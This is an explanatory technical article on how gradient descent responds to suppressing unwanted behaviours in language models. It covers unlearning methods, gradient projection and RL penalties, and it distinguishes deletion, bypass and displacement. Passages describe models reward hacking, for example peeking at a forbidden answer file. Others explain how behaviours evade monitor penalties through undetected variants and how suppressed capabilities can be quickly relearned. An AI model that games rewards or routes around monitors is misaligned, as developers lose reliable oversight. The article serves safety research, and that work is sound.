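# How gradient descent responds to direct suppression of unwanted model behaviours

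## What suppression is and what can happen to a suppressed behaviour

Suppression is any training step meant to make a neural network's behaviour or capability rarer, whether by penalising it, training against it or blocking its representation inside the network. A behaviour is what a model does on given inputs, and a capability is what it could do with little prompting or further training. Developers of language models suppress behaviours such as flattery, help with weapons and cheating on programming tasks, and the suppressed model usually looks better on their tests. That improvement doesn't show whether training has deleted whatever produced the behaviour or has only changed what reaches the output. The answer depends on how training alters a network.

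### How training changes a model

A language model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Suppose a developer wants a model to be better at maths, but the only worked solutions available are in pirate speech. The developer fine-tunes the model on these solutions (trains the already trained model a little further). It gets better at maths, but it also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. This example comes from *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay of 5 February 2026 by Thomas McGrath, chief scientist of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks.

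A single training step goes like this. The model reads part of a solution, and a loss function measures how little probability it gave to the token that really comes next. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the next token is "Arr" and the model gave it a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9; at 0.05 it would be about 3.0. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, where each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose by a tiny amount. Every weight moves a small distance the other way:

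$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. The formula has no term that separates the arithmetic from the "Arr". *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that training does not favour one internal feature over another if both reduce the loss equally well.

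Reinforcement learning replaces the text to imitate with a score. The model samples its own answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and the update raises the probability of answers that scored well compared with the others. Most setups also include a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the model it started from. With π for the trained model, π₀ for the starting model and β for the strength of the KL penalty, the objective is to maximise the average of r(x, y), the reward for answer y to prompt x, minus β times the divergence between π and π₀. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the known exact solution:

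$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right)$$

One extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, and no finite reward or deduction reduces a probability to zero. A grader that checks only the final number gives a correct pirate answer and a correct plain answer the same reward, so their odds relative to each other don't change.

### The forms of direct suppression

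The most general form adds a penalty to the task loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\, \omega(\theta)$$

R is the task loss, ω measures how much of the unwanted behaviour there is (the average probability of pirate words, say), and λ sets the penalty's weight. Fel and colleagues note that a finite λ does not guarantee that ω falls below the limit the developer intended. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, give an example that can be worked out by hand. Their small network compresses 16 input features and then reconstructs them. They kept the ordinary loss on one feature, B, and added a penalty of 16 times the square of B's output. If the true value is t and the output is y, the sum (y − t)² + 16y² is smallest at y = t/17. The best output for B is therefore much smaller than the true value, but it still ranks inputs in exactly the same order.

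A developer can also train on replacement answers. In the crudest version the model learns to reply "I don't know" to the questions at issue, with the ordinary loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$, and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) gives its loss as

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

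where ρ(y) is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the trained model gives answer y and the probability that a frozen reference copy gives it, β is a scaling factor, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the dispreferred one, compared with where the reference had them. McGrath concedes in a footnote that pairs of pirate and plain solutions to the same problem might well fix the toy example.

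Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. It is common in unlearning, training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge or skills while keeping the rest. The data whose content the model should lose form the forget set; the data on which it should stay good form the retain set. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a software framework for comparing such methods, writes the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{forget}}\, \ell(y|x)$$

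which is the usual loss ℓ with its sign flipped. Since ℓ has no upper limit, ascent has no natural place to stop. The variant GradDiff adds normal training on the retain set, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the dispreferred half of the DPO loss, which makes training more stable. Another method, RMU, goes for the activations, the numbers that the inner layers compute on the way to an answer, and distorts them on forget-set text.

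In reinforcement learning, the natural way to suppress a behaviour is to deduct from the reward, giving r′ = r − λs, where s is a detector's score for the unwanted behaviour. The detector may be a second language model acting as judge or a probe, which is a small classifier that detects a property from the model's activations. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares deducting in proportion to the score, deducting a fixed amount when the score is above a threshold, and dropping flagged answers from training.

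Gradient projection changes the update and leaves the loss unchanged. If v is a unit vector that represents "pirate", the developer replaces the gradient g with g − (g·v)v, so that the step has no component along v. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a related method, removes the unwanted directions from the activations. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) writes this as $h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$, where the columns of Q are the unwanted directions. The removal applies in both the forward and backward passes.

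### Deletion, bypass and displacement

Say the developer has applied one of these and the pirate has gone quiet. Three different things may have happened.

Deletion means that the weights no longer contain the mechanism behind the behaviour, so teaching the model pirate speech again would take about as much training as teaching a model that never had it. Bypass means that the mechanism stays in the weights but is no longer used on the training inputs. A small change near the output may be enough to suppress "Arr" on maths questions. Displacement means that the behaviour continues in another form, context or internal representation that the penalty does not cover. The model might drop every word on the penalty's list but keep the nautical metaphors, or it might stop using pirate speech for algebra but still use it for history.

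Other papers define these terms differently. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues for reserving the word "unlearning" for methods that leave the model close to indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the forget set. By that standard, refusal training, likelihood suppression and scrambling activations are not unlearning and have different aims. The standard requires an identifiable forget set, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) observes that a general ability such as edge detection may come from too many different examples to identify one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) more leniently counts a capability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it. It therefore classes NPO and RMU as erasure, while acknowledging that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. In the stricter vocabulary, such fast relearning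 is a sign of bypass.

Testing a model on ordinary prompts cannot show which of the three has occurred, because all of them can produce the same answers on those prompts. A test set covers a limited number of inputs, and many different weight settings give the same outputs on them. The scores can also be misleading, because many benchmarks, as Yoon and colleagues show, treat low overlap with the reference answer as proof of forgetting. A model that refuses everything gets a near-perfect score, while a model that never saw the data scores worse because it still gets some answers partly right.

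Samanta and colleagues' toy network shows the gap. They measured how well B's output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the first layer frozen, the penalised output scored 0.505, averaged over 100 networks, so anyone testing only the output would have concluded that B was gone. When they restored only the bias on B's output (a constant added before the final threshold), the score rose to 0.815. This is bypass, although freezing the first layer guaranteed that the signal would remain. When they let the first layer train as fast as the rest, the length of B's contribution to the compressed code shrank from 0.2000 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias gave a score of only 0.501. This is much nearer to deletion, though traces of B could still be detected with more flexible predictors.

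### Dormant and contested behaviours

In the dormant case, nothing else in training rewards the suppressed behaviour. For example, the developer may now be training the model on maths solutions in plain English while also penalising pirate words. Once pirate words are rare, the penalty has little further effect, so the machinery that produces them can remain in the weights, unused. Other training can still damage it. In the toy network, training only the other 15 outputs was enough to weaken B, because B's signal interfered with theirs.

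In the contested case the data or the reward still call for the behaviour. The solutions are still in pirate speech, each "Arr" the model fails to predict costs it loss, and the penalty and the task pull against each other at every step. Fel and colleagues have an equation for a simple linear version of this, in which a fixed projection P blocks the direction that originally carried an unwanted feature $x_\bullet$. The weights that read the feature then change as

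$$\dot{W}_\bullet = -(Pw)\, \mathbb{E}(\delta\, x_\bullet)$$

where w is the readout that turns activations into a prediction and δ is the prediction error. The average of δ times $x_\bullet$ is what drives regrowth. If the feature helps to predict the target, blocking it leaves an error that correlates with it, and a new encoding starts to grow at once along directions that the projection leaves open. If the feature is no help, the average is zero and nothing gets rebuilt. The dormant and the contested case are the same equation with a different number in it.

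The exact solution for reinforcement learning gives a similar picture. Suppose raters' enjoyment of pirate talk adds $a$ to the reward, and a detector deducts $\lambda$ whenever it fires. The odds of a detected pirate answer change by a factor of $e^{(a-\lambda)/\beta}$, so a deduction larger than $a$ makes that answer less likely. But the odds of an answer that pleases the raters just as much without setting off the detector rise by the full factor of $e^{a/\beta}$. In this idealised setting, whether training rewards displacement therefore depends on what the detector misses, while the size of the deduction determines whether the detected behaviour becomes more or less likely.

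In practice, developers want models to stop inventing facts. But human raters like confident answers and cannot always check them, as McGrath remarked in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution.

### The principle of not fighting gradient descent

McGrath's essay makes this a general rule for intentional design, Goodfire's programme to control what a network learns from each example using tools that read its internals: "a key principle of intentional design is not to fight against gradient descent". McGrath argues that many approaches fail because they push against what gradient descent would otherwise teach the model. The essay's example is gradient projection. If the data imply that the model needs a concept, projecting out a fixed direction for it will eventually fail, since "the model will find a new way to express that concept". In the pirate case, McGrath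 says flatly that "the model routes around the projection". On the podcast in March 2026, McGrath said this happens because components that support pirate speech are spread throughout the network, so if the developer removes that part of the gradient halfway through the network, later components take over.

The "if" in the projection example limits the prediction to contested behaviours. The spoken version, in which gradient descent "will always win", drops that limit. The essay also reports no experiment on the pirate. It is best to treat the principle as a hypothesis about contested behaviours. The word "eventually" makes it hard to refute, because a penalty that has held so far may not have been applied for long enough.

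Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, insisted in the same interview that the company's proposed alternative is to reshape the loss so that the gradient no longer points towards the unwanted behaviour, rather than to block updates. The method sketched in the essay splits a gradient into labelled parts and selects among them. A commenter in the forum thread *goodfire and training on interpretability* doubted that this escapes the problem, since the pressure would move into whichever parts nobody had labelled correctly.

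Much practical work assumes the opposite, that a broad and accurate enough penalty does remove the behaviour, and there is evidence for this. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* studies reward hacking, which is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. It finds less reward hacking where the monitor's penalty makes up a larger part of the reward (a correlation of −0.65), but warns that a penalty which dominates the reward may mainly teach evasion. Nine months after the essay, Fel and colleagues, with McGrath as one of two senior authors, reported that penalties on internal concepts substantially reduced unwanted behaviour in image classifiers and in language models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the reward favoured peeking at a forbidden answer file, and a deduction almost entirely stopped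 the peeking. An honest strategy could earn the same full reward in that task, but not with the pirate data, where no plain-English answer predicts "Arr".

Fel and colleagues still expect evasion when an objective constrains one region of the network's internal representations while the task continues to reward the concept. If they are right, a wider penalty should help, and so should giving the network a second way to earn the reward. McGrath's rule, taken literally, predicts that a wider penalty will only delay the behaviour's return if the data continue to require it.

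## What theory predicts: small changes, fading penalties and many alternative routes

Gradient descent can usually reduce a penalty through many different weight changes. Three calculations, simple enough to solve on paper, show which change it makes, how strongly the penalty still affects the weights once the behaviour is rare, and how a blocked concept can return by another route. They illustrate mechanisms but do not model a real network, where billions of weights serve many tasks at once.

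### Closing a gate or deleting a capability

Suppose the strength b of a behaviour is the product of two weights:

$$b = g\,c$$

Here c is the capability, for example how well the network can compose pirate speech, and g is a gate that sets how much of it reaches the output. At the start g = 1 and c = 10, so b = gc = 10. The developer adds a penalty of ½b². Setting either g or c to zero would remove the penalty, but g is only 1 unit from zero, while c is 10 units away.

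Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so training time t runs continuously. Each weight moves at minus the derivative of the penalty:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -g\,c^2, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = -g^2 c$$

At the start g falls at a rate of 100 and c at a rate of only 10. The smaller weight gets the larger push, because its effect on b is multiplied by the larger one. As g shrinks, the push on c dies away with the square of g. To see where this ends, multiply the equation for c by 2c and the one for g by 2g, and subtract:

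$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(c^2 - g^2\right) = -2g^2c^2 + 2g^2c^2 = 0$$

So c² − g² stays at its starting value of 99. When the behaviour reaches zero, g = 0 and c = √99, or about 9.95. This is a clear case of bypass, because the behaviour has disappeared from the output while the capability has shrunk by only half a per cent.

Now suppose someone retrains the network towards b = 10, with the loss ½(10 − gc)². The behaviour grows as

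$$\frac{db}{dt} = (10 - b)\,(g^2 + c^2)$$

and since c is still large, the second factor stays between 99 and 101. Reaching 90 per cent of the target takes about 0.023 time units. For comparison, take a network that never had the behaviour and starts from g = c = 0.1. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case for networks without nonlinearities. With s for the target, and b₀ and b₁ for the starting and final strength, the time is

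$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\frac{b_1\,(s - b_0)}{b_0\,(s - b_1)}$$

which gives 0.455 for s = 10, b₀ = 0.01 and b₁ = 9. The suppressed network relearns roughly twenty times faster. The exact factor means little, since it depends on how small the fresh network's weights are: starting from 0.01 instead of 0.1 raises it to about thirty, and starting from 1 lowers it to about ten.

With the sizes reversed, g = 10 and c = 1, the same equations take c to zero and leave g at 9.95. The capability disappears and the gate stays open. The penalty does not distinguish a gate from a capability, so which one disappears depends only on their relative size.

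In the reversed case, retraining also brings b back in 0.023 time units, because the equations are symmetric, even though the capability had really gone. When the capability is a single number, a fast return therefore doesn't prove that it survived. Real capabilities have many parts, so a better test is to retrain on part of a behaviour and check whether the rest returns. Suppose c is a list of 1,000 numbers, one for each pirate phrase, all behind the same gate. If training closed the gate, retraining on one phrase reopens it and the other 999 return as well, whereas if training deleted the list, only the retrained phrase returns.

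Weight decay turns bypass into deletion, provided that training runs long enough and no other task needs c. It shrinks every weight by a constant fraction λ per unit of time, so the difference c² − g² decays as 99e^(−2λt). *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) proves more generally that every conserved quantity of plain gradient flow has such a shrinking counterpart under weight decay. With λ = 0.01, the gate still closes within a few hundredths of a time unit, while the capability fades by 1 per cent per unit. After 100 units, c is about 3.7 and relearning (with the decay switched off) takes 0.13 units. After 300, c is about 0.5 and relearning takes 0.36 units, compared with 0.455 for a fresh network.

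### Balanced weights

Saxe and colleagues trace the conservation law for two weights to a symmetry: multiplying one weight by some factor and dividing the other by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, found the same law in networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. At every neuron, gradient flow preserves the difference between the summed squares of the incoming and the outgoing weights. This is true for any differentiable loss, including one with a penalty. If the summed squares of a neuron's incoming weights exceed those of its outgoing weights by 99, no penalty can bring the incoming sum below 99.

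That protects the size of the weights but not their content. Unlike the single number c, a neuron's many incoming weights can change direction, and so detect something else, while their total size stays the same.

The same theorem also weakens the case for bypass. Networks usually start training with small weights, so the differences start near zero, and gradient flow keeps them there. Take a balanced pair, g = c = √10, which again gives b = 10. The penalty now shrinks both weights equally, and

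$$b(t) = \frac{1}{2t + 0.1}$$

After 50 time units both weights have fallen to 0.1, exactly where the fresh network started, and relearning takes the full 0.455 time units. A plain penalty has therefore caused deletion without weight decay, but slowly. In the unbalanced pair, b falls to 0.01 in about 0.07 time units, some 700 times sooner.

So the calculation predicts bypass when a small weight controls a large capability, and gradual deletion when the two are similar in size. A speaking style that light fine-tuning has attached to a skill from pretraining might be one such unbalanced pair, but the mathematics can't show how common these pairs are in a language model.

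### A push that fades with success

Penalties on probabilities add another problem. Let the network show the behaviour with probability

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where z is a score that the network computes, and let the penalty be −log(1 − p), the ordinary loss for an example that teaches the model not to do something. Its derivative with respect to z is p itself, so

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -p$$

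The push is as strong as the behaviour is frequent. At p = 0.5 it is 0.5, and at p = 0.0001 it is 5,000 times weaker. For small p, p is close to $e^z$, and z then falls only like −log t. Opposite training, with the loss −log p, pushes with a strength of 1 − p, which is close to 1 nearly all the way back. Starting from z = 0, the exact solutions give:

| Time under the penalty | z | p | Opposite training needed to restore p = 0.5 |
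|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.2 | 0.10 | 3.1 |
| 100 | −4.6 | 0.010 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | −6.9 | 0.0010 | 7.9 |
| 10,000 | −9.2 | 0.00010 | 10.2 |

About 10 units of opposite training undo 10,000 units of suppression. Doubling the length of the suppression adds only about 0.7 units to the opposite training needed to undo it.

The logarithm also appears in logistic regression. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights grow like log t and the loss falls like 1/t whenever some linear rule can classify every training example correctly. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) finds the same logarithmic growth with steps so large that the loss may rise and fall during training.

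How much the push fades depends on the form of the penalty. Gradient ascent, which minimises log p on the unwanted text, pushes z down with a strength of 1 − p, which barely fades. After 10,000 time units z would be near −10,000, and undoing that would take about as long. The drawback is that gradient ascent keeps pushing on weights that other behaviours share.

The optimiser also affects how much a fading penalty changes the weights. Adam, which most language-model training uses, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. If the penalty were the only thing acting on a weight, Adam would keep the steps steady as the penalty's gradient shrank. In a language model, however, many examples contribute to each weight's gradient and Adam rescales their sum, so a penalty that has faded relative to the rest still contributes little to the step.

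### Reinforcement learning and behaviours that never get sampled

Suppose a model loses one point of reward whenever it shows the behaviour. Its average reward is −p, and the gradient with respect to z is −p(1 − p), which fades as p approaches zero, like the penalty above. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the general rule that the gradient on an action's score is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage, which is how much its reward exceeds the average.

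Here, however, reversing the suppression is just as slow. Rewarding the behaviour gives a push of p(1 − p), so undoing 10,000 time units of suppression takes about 10,000 units of reward. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a general form of this. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one outcome, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the others, and a model that has settled on a fallback answer hardly moves back towards solving the task. The thousandfold asymmetry in the table therefore applies only to retraining on examples of the behaviour. The behaviour would be hard to revive through later reinforcement learning that never shows the model an example.

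The problem remains even when training accounts for every possible output instead of a sample. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) compared training under two reward functions that differ only on outputs with a tiny starting probability. With exact gradients, the two resulting models stay close throughout a fixed training time. A penalty on an improbable output is a difference of this kind, so including it hardly changes the model over that time. The guarantee covers a simplified model with one prompt, and the starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

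Real training relies on samples, which makes the problem worse. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training directly reduces the probability of a bad output only if the model happens to produce it during training. Otherwise the probability can fall only indirectly, because other outputs become more likely or because the effect of training on a similar output carries over. If a behaviour has a probability of one in a million and the training run samples 100,000 answers, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the behaviour never appears and so is never penalised. At that rate, a billion user queries would produce it about a thousand times.

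Many current methods sample a group of answers to each prompt and compare their rewards within the group. If all the rewards are equal, the gradient is zero. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the probability that none of K answers succeeds as (1 − p)^K, where p is the probability that a single answer succeeds. The same formula applies to an unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour appears in 1 per cent of answers and each group has 16 answers, about 85 per cent of groups contain no instance of it.

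Zhao and colleagues show the stall in a small experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and rewarded answers that a classifier rated as non-toxic. Answers were at most two tokens long, so they could calculate the exact total probability of answers containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this total quickly at first, but little further after that. Their own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find low-reward answers that the main model is still fairly likely to give, and then directly lowers their probability. It kept reducing the total to a much lower level, at almost the same average reward, even though it made half as many updates to the main model for the same number of samples. The penalty therefore fades because the usual sampling rarely finds the remaining bad answers, and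 a developer who knows how to find them can keep reducing their probability.

When a penalty makes one answer less likely, other answers must become more likely. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, an answer's score rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage. If an undetected variant of the behaviour has a probability of 0.2, the honest answer has 0.1, and both earn the same reward, the variant's score rises twice as fast and its lead widens. A strong enough KL penalty would limit this. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a case without one, in which a mediocre response starts out twice as likely as the best one and all other responses earn nothing. As training makes those other responses less likely, the mediocre one extends its lead, and the best one's probability becomes exponentially small before it can recover. Because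 responses that are already common gain the most when another is penalised, displacement is likely where a model already has an undetected habit close to the penalised one.

### Blocking one carrier of a concept

In the calculations so far, nothing else in training called for the behaviour. Gradient projection faces the contested case, in which the data still demand the concept. Let s be the concept, for example how pirate-like the current text is, scaled to a variance of 1. One internal feature carries it cleanly, and the developer blocks that feature. There remain k other features, each of which correlates with s only weakly:

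$$x_i = r\,s + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\; n_i$$

where r = 0.3 and the noise terms $n_i$ are independent. A single such feature accounts for r², or 9 per cent, of the variation in s. When a later layer adds up all k of them, the parts that come from s reinforce each other and the noise partly cancels. The sum has a covariance of kr with s and a variance of k + k(k − 1)r², so the share of the concept that it recovers is

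$$R^2 = \frac{k\,r^2}{1 + (k-1)\,r^2}$$

| Features left (k) | Share of the concept recoverable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Test designers use the same formula to predict how much more reliable an exam becomes with more questions.

Gradient descent finds this sum without searching, because the leftover prediction error pushes every remaining feature's readout weight in the right direction from the first step. These pushes add up. If the readout weights start at zero and the target is s itself, the combined output approaches its limit at a rate of 1 + (k − 1)r², compared with a rate of 1 for the clean feature alone. With 100 weak features, the substitute forms about ten times faster than the original would.

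The projected gradient shows the same thing from another side. Removing the component of g along v leaves a step that still lowers the task loss, at a rate of

$$|g|^2\,(1 - \cos^2\phi)$$

where φ is the angle between g and v. If the blocked direction accounts for half of the gradient's squared length, the loss still falls half as fast as before. It stops falling only if the whole gradient lies along v. In the dormant case the weak features get no push, so the calculation supports McGrath's prediction for contested behaviours only.

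Under the formula, wider penalties also do poorly. If a developer finds and blocks 900 out of 1,000 weak carriers, the remaining 100 still recover 91 per cent of the concept. Instead of blocking features one by one, the developer can treat the list of every feature's covariance with s as a direction and project that single direction out of the activations. Each feature then has zero correlation with s, and no linear readout can recover the concept. This works however many carriers there are, but the developer has to know all of them and keep up as training changes the earlier layers and creates new ones. Goodfire's essay lists this drift in what a model's components mean among the hardest open problems for its own programme.

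This result depends mostly on the assumption that the features' noise is independent. If the features share some noise, so that any two correlate at 0.3 instead of the 0.09 that the concept alone would cause, the recoverable share cannot exceed 30 per cent, however many features there are.

### Room to move in high dimensions

Counting dimensions connects these examples to real networks. Suppose a penalty depends on 10,000 output values and the model has a billion weights. For small changes, each output value rules out at most one direction in weight space, so the weights can still move in at least 999,990,000 independent directions without affecting any of those values, and therefore without changing the penalty.

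When many solutions fit the data, gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss, starting from zero, ends at the one with the smallest weights, as Soudry and colleagues recall. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model, so the equivalent solution is the one that fits the new data with the smallest total change to the weights. The gate example comes close to this rule although it isn't linear. The nearest point with b = 0 is g = 0, c = 10, and the penalty takes the weights to g = 0, c = 9.95. For a large network the rule is only an approximation, which gets worse the further training moves the weights.

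Two models with equal outputs can therefore differ internally, and in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) calculated how quickly further training reveals the difference. They take two models with identical outputs, keep the internal features fixed, and update only the final layer on one example. The models can disagree after one step, and the disagreement summed over all examples depends on exactly how differently they represent the inputs. In the gate example, a suppressed network with g = 0 and c = 9.95 and a fresh one with g = c = 0.1 have almost the same output. One step of size 0.001 towards the target brings b to 0.99 in the suppressed network and 0.01 in the fresh one.

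Studies of image classifiers confirm that good solutions are not isolated points. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), Draxler and colleagues built continuous paths between the weights of random pairs of independently trained networks. Along these paths, the training loss stayed almost constant and the test error rose only slightly. Garipov and colleagues proposed a similar procedure the same year. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) applied it to networks with different starting weights and training recipes, and found a path with reasonably high accuracy for every pair considered. A large part of a network's weights can therefore change while its predictions stay good.

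These paths show that good solutions can vary widely, but they don't show that training with a penalty will find one that hides a behaviour. The good solutions also include ones in which the machinery behind the behaviour is gone. *Model Merging* (2026), a review, adds that the supporting theory covers particular regimes, not deep networks in general.

Evidence that useful changes can be small comes from fine-tuning itself. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only d numbers and used a fixed random projection P to spread them over all the weights:

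$$\theta = \theta_0 + P\,\theta_d$$

They then looked for the smallest d that reached 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, could learn to recognise paraphrases when only about 200 numbers were adjusted, and duplicate questions with about 800. The smaller BERT-Base needed about 1,600 and 8,000 respectively. Across many models, larger ones tended to need fewer. The number also fell steadily during pretraining in a RoBERTa-Base that they trained from scratch.

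A pretrained model may be able to satisfy a new demand, including a suppression penalty, through a change that is tiny compared with what it has learned, and an equally tiny change may reverse it. The projection was random, so the 200 directions weren't special. A model with 300 million weights has room for over a million non-overlapping sets of 200 directions, so ruling out one set leaves many others. However, Aghajanyan and colleagues measured classification tasks, not the removal of a behaviour. Each random direction also changes weights across the whole network, so moving in a few directions doesn't mean changing only a few weights.

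### The slow loss of unused machinery

In the gate example without weight decay, a dormant capability lasts forever. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, show why it doesn't in practice. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol can expand in several interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these rules, with no explicit penalty for using the others. The models' use of the deleted rules soon fell from one half to almost nothing. But they still treated a deleted expression in the context as equivalent to its surviving synonyms, and made correct predictions from it, for orders of magnitude more steps before this ability faded too.

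Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If the gradient's sign fluctuates at random, the weight moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η when the gradient is steady and 1/η² when it is noisy. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates, and the suppression curves coincided under the 1/η scaling and the forgetting curves under the 1/η² scaling. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression would take ten times as many steps, and loss of the underlying representations a hundred times as many.

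To check that noise was the cause, they changed the loss to ignore any alternative whose score was already far enough below the top one. The steady push disappeared and the use of deleted rules stopped falling, but the representations decayed exactly as before. Weight decay with coefficient λ could make the representations disappear faster, in about 1/(ηλ) steps, or 100,000 for η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. A pull towards the pretrained weights could prevent their disappearance altogether.

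Bypass is therefore temporary. Between the two timescales, the behaviour is gone but its machinery is intact, and long after the second, the machinery is gone too. Most fine-tuning is short and uses low learning rates, so it probably ends between the two. Luo and colleagues also saw this pattern in a model they trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone, but they saw it only in limited cases in open coding models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

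### Shared parts and real optimisers

In real networks, unwanted behaviours share weights with other behaviours, which all three worked examples ignore. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compared the gradients from data that an image classifier should forget with the gradients from data it should keep. In ordinary networks the two were almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.990 in one architecture and 0.999 in another. At a cosine of 0.990, only 14 per cent of the forgetting gradient's length lies in directions that don't directly affect the retained data. Networks that kept training long after they had fitted their data, until they suddenly generalised well, had cosines of 0.43 to 0.52, which puts 85 to 90 per cent of the gradient's length in those directions.

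Sharing machinery between tasks can preserve a capability. If the gate example includes a second task that needs c to be 10, with a loss of ½(c − 10)², weight decay with λ = 0.01 lowers c only to 9.9, and the machinery survives as long as the second task remains. But sharing can also weaken a feature, as it did in Samanta and colleagues' toy network. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger in a given model.

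Removing a behaviour can require a model to learn something new. Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which a model relies on a simple shortcut because a more complex cue points the wrong way in a small group of examples, which cancels out its usefulness elsewhere. A model trained from scratch without that group, however small, learns the complex cue and barely uses the shortcut. Unlearning by training on random labels fails to make this switch. If the group is 1 per cent of the data, the shortcut ends up about 50 times as strong as the complex cue. Gradient ascent reaches the right balance, but it can take nearly as long as retraining from scratch. The smallest change that hides a behaviour can therefore differ greatly from the change that would produce a model never trained on the examples that caused it.

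*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) derives a limit on how much unlearning can delay relearning, but it assumes a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Even the loss for g times c does not have that shape, so general bounds like this one cannot replace the worked examples.

The conservation law depends on the optimiser. Marcotte and colleagues show that it holds approximately for ordinary gradient descent on random batches, with an error that scales with the square of the step size, and they extend it to attention layers and networks with skip connections. But in *Keep the Momentum*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024) found that no conservation law remains for ReLU networks trained with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

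Adam also breaks the conservation law. A simplified version of Adam uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight at the same speed. In the gate example this conserves |c| − |g| instead of c² − g², so the weights go from 1 and 10 to 0 and 9. This is still bypass, though relearning by gradient flow takes 0.028 time units instead of 0.023. For anything larger than one weight per layer, however, the 2025 analysis found no conserved quantity. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) proves that the balance between layers can drift when every weight has its own step size, and bounds the speed of the drift by how much the step sizes differ. Layers that start out balanced may be more likely to stay that way. In the idealised linear networks of *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026), layers that start out equal stay equal under Adam too. In the gate example, equal weights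 are the case where a penalty deletes the capability along with the behaviour.

Without the law, nothing guarantees that a large capability survives behind a closed gate, but nothing guarantees its deletion either.

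## Tests that try to bring a suppressed behaviour back

Researchers test whether a suppressed capability survives in a real network by briefly fine-tuning the network and measuring how fast the behaviour returns.

### How a retraining test works

The tester suppresses a behaviour, confirms on ordinary prompts that it is gone, and fine-tunes the model for a limited number of steps. The tester then compares how quickly it returns with how quickly a model that never learned the material acquires the behaviour. The best control has the same architecture and training data, except for the forget set.

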